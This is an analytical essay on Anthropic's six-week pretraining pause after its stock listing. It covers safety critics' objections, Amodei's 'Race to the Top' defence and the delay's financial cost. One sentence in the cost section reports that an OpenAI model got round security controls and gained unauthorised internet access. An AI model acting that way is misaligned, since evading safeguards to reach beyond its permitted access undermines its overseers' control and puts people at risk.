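Many people who work on AI safety had turned against Anthropic before the announcement. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety concerns, spoke to them. Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, some of them arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to self-improving AI.

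These critics object to the race itself, so a short delay does not address their objection. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised that figure to 85, and he thinks the driver needs to stop. Amodei had also used a car analogy on the first day of trading, when he suggested driving at 90 miles an hour instead of 200, but his driver can see the road.

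Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US seeks an agreement with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China.

Under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter called Archimedes questioned whether the delay was real. He or she asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they have not seen the original schedule. Another commenter replied that someone inside Anthropic would probably speak up if the pause were fake. The filing is better evidence that the delay is real. If it describes the same delay, Anthropic first disclosed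 it in a document that exposes the company to lawsuits over false statements, a month before it could win any praise for the delay. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who might be able to check.

In reply to the broader criticism, Amodei argues that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes careful developers can make it safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He defends the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in it. He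 also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the mission.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, used illustrative numbers to argue for staying in the race. If advanced AI built quickly has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. The argument assumes that Anthropic's participation does not change how fast or how carefully the others work. Amodei thinks it makes them more careful, but he concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, which is the critics' main point.

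Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect on recruiting exists but considers the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate". He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can still pull others upward, though less strongly, without leading the race. If so, the Race to the Top is a reason to be near the front but a weaker reason to be first. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes does not.

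Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The delay counts somewhat against that reading. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a slight slowdown without waiting for Congress or a promise from its competitors.

### A small cost in favourable conditions

If the full six-week delay carried through to the model's release, and each month cost $0.9 billion in revenue, as in the rough calculation for the third quarter, Anthropic would lose about $1.2 billion, or around 1% of what it had just raised. The loss could be much larger if a competitor used the time to win over customers, or close to nothing if research made up for the delay. Losing more than 100 people from the teams that build models may eventually cost more than the late start.

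Anthropic was also unusually well placed to bear the cost. Its founders controlled the general vote, so no investor could have blocked the decision, and the company had no need to sell more shares soon. It had also released new models three weeks earlier. OpenAI, which had no public shareholders, had also delayed training in September, after one of its models got round security controls and gained unauthorised internet access. A company therefore doesn't have to be listed to make such a decision, and Anthropic's example suggests that a listing doesn't prevent a delay, at least on this scale.

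The share price rose, so the announcement did not show what happens when shareholders object. If Anthropic had already decided on the delay by 26 October, the announcement is also little evidence of how the listing affects its decisions. January is likely to be more informative. Amodei has said that the delay will continue if the safeguards are not good enough, and by then Anthropic will be preparing the first results that analysts can compare with their forecasts. An extension would be the first delay to a frontier model that Anthropic had clearly chosen as a listed company.
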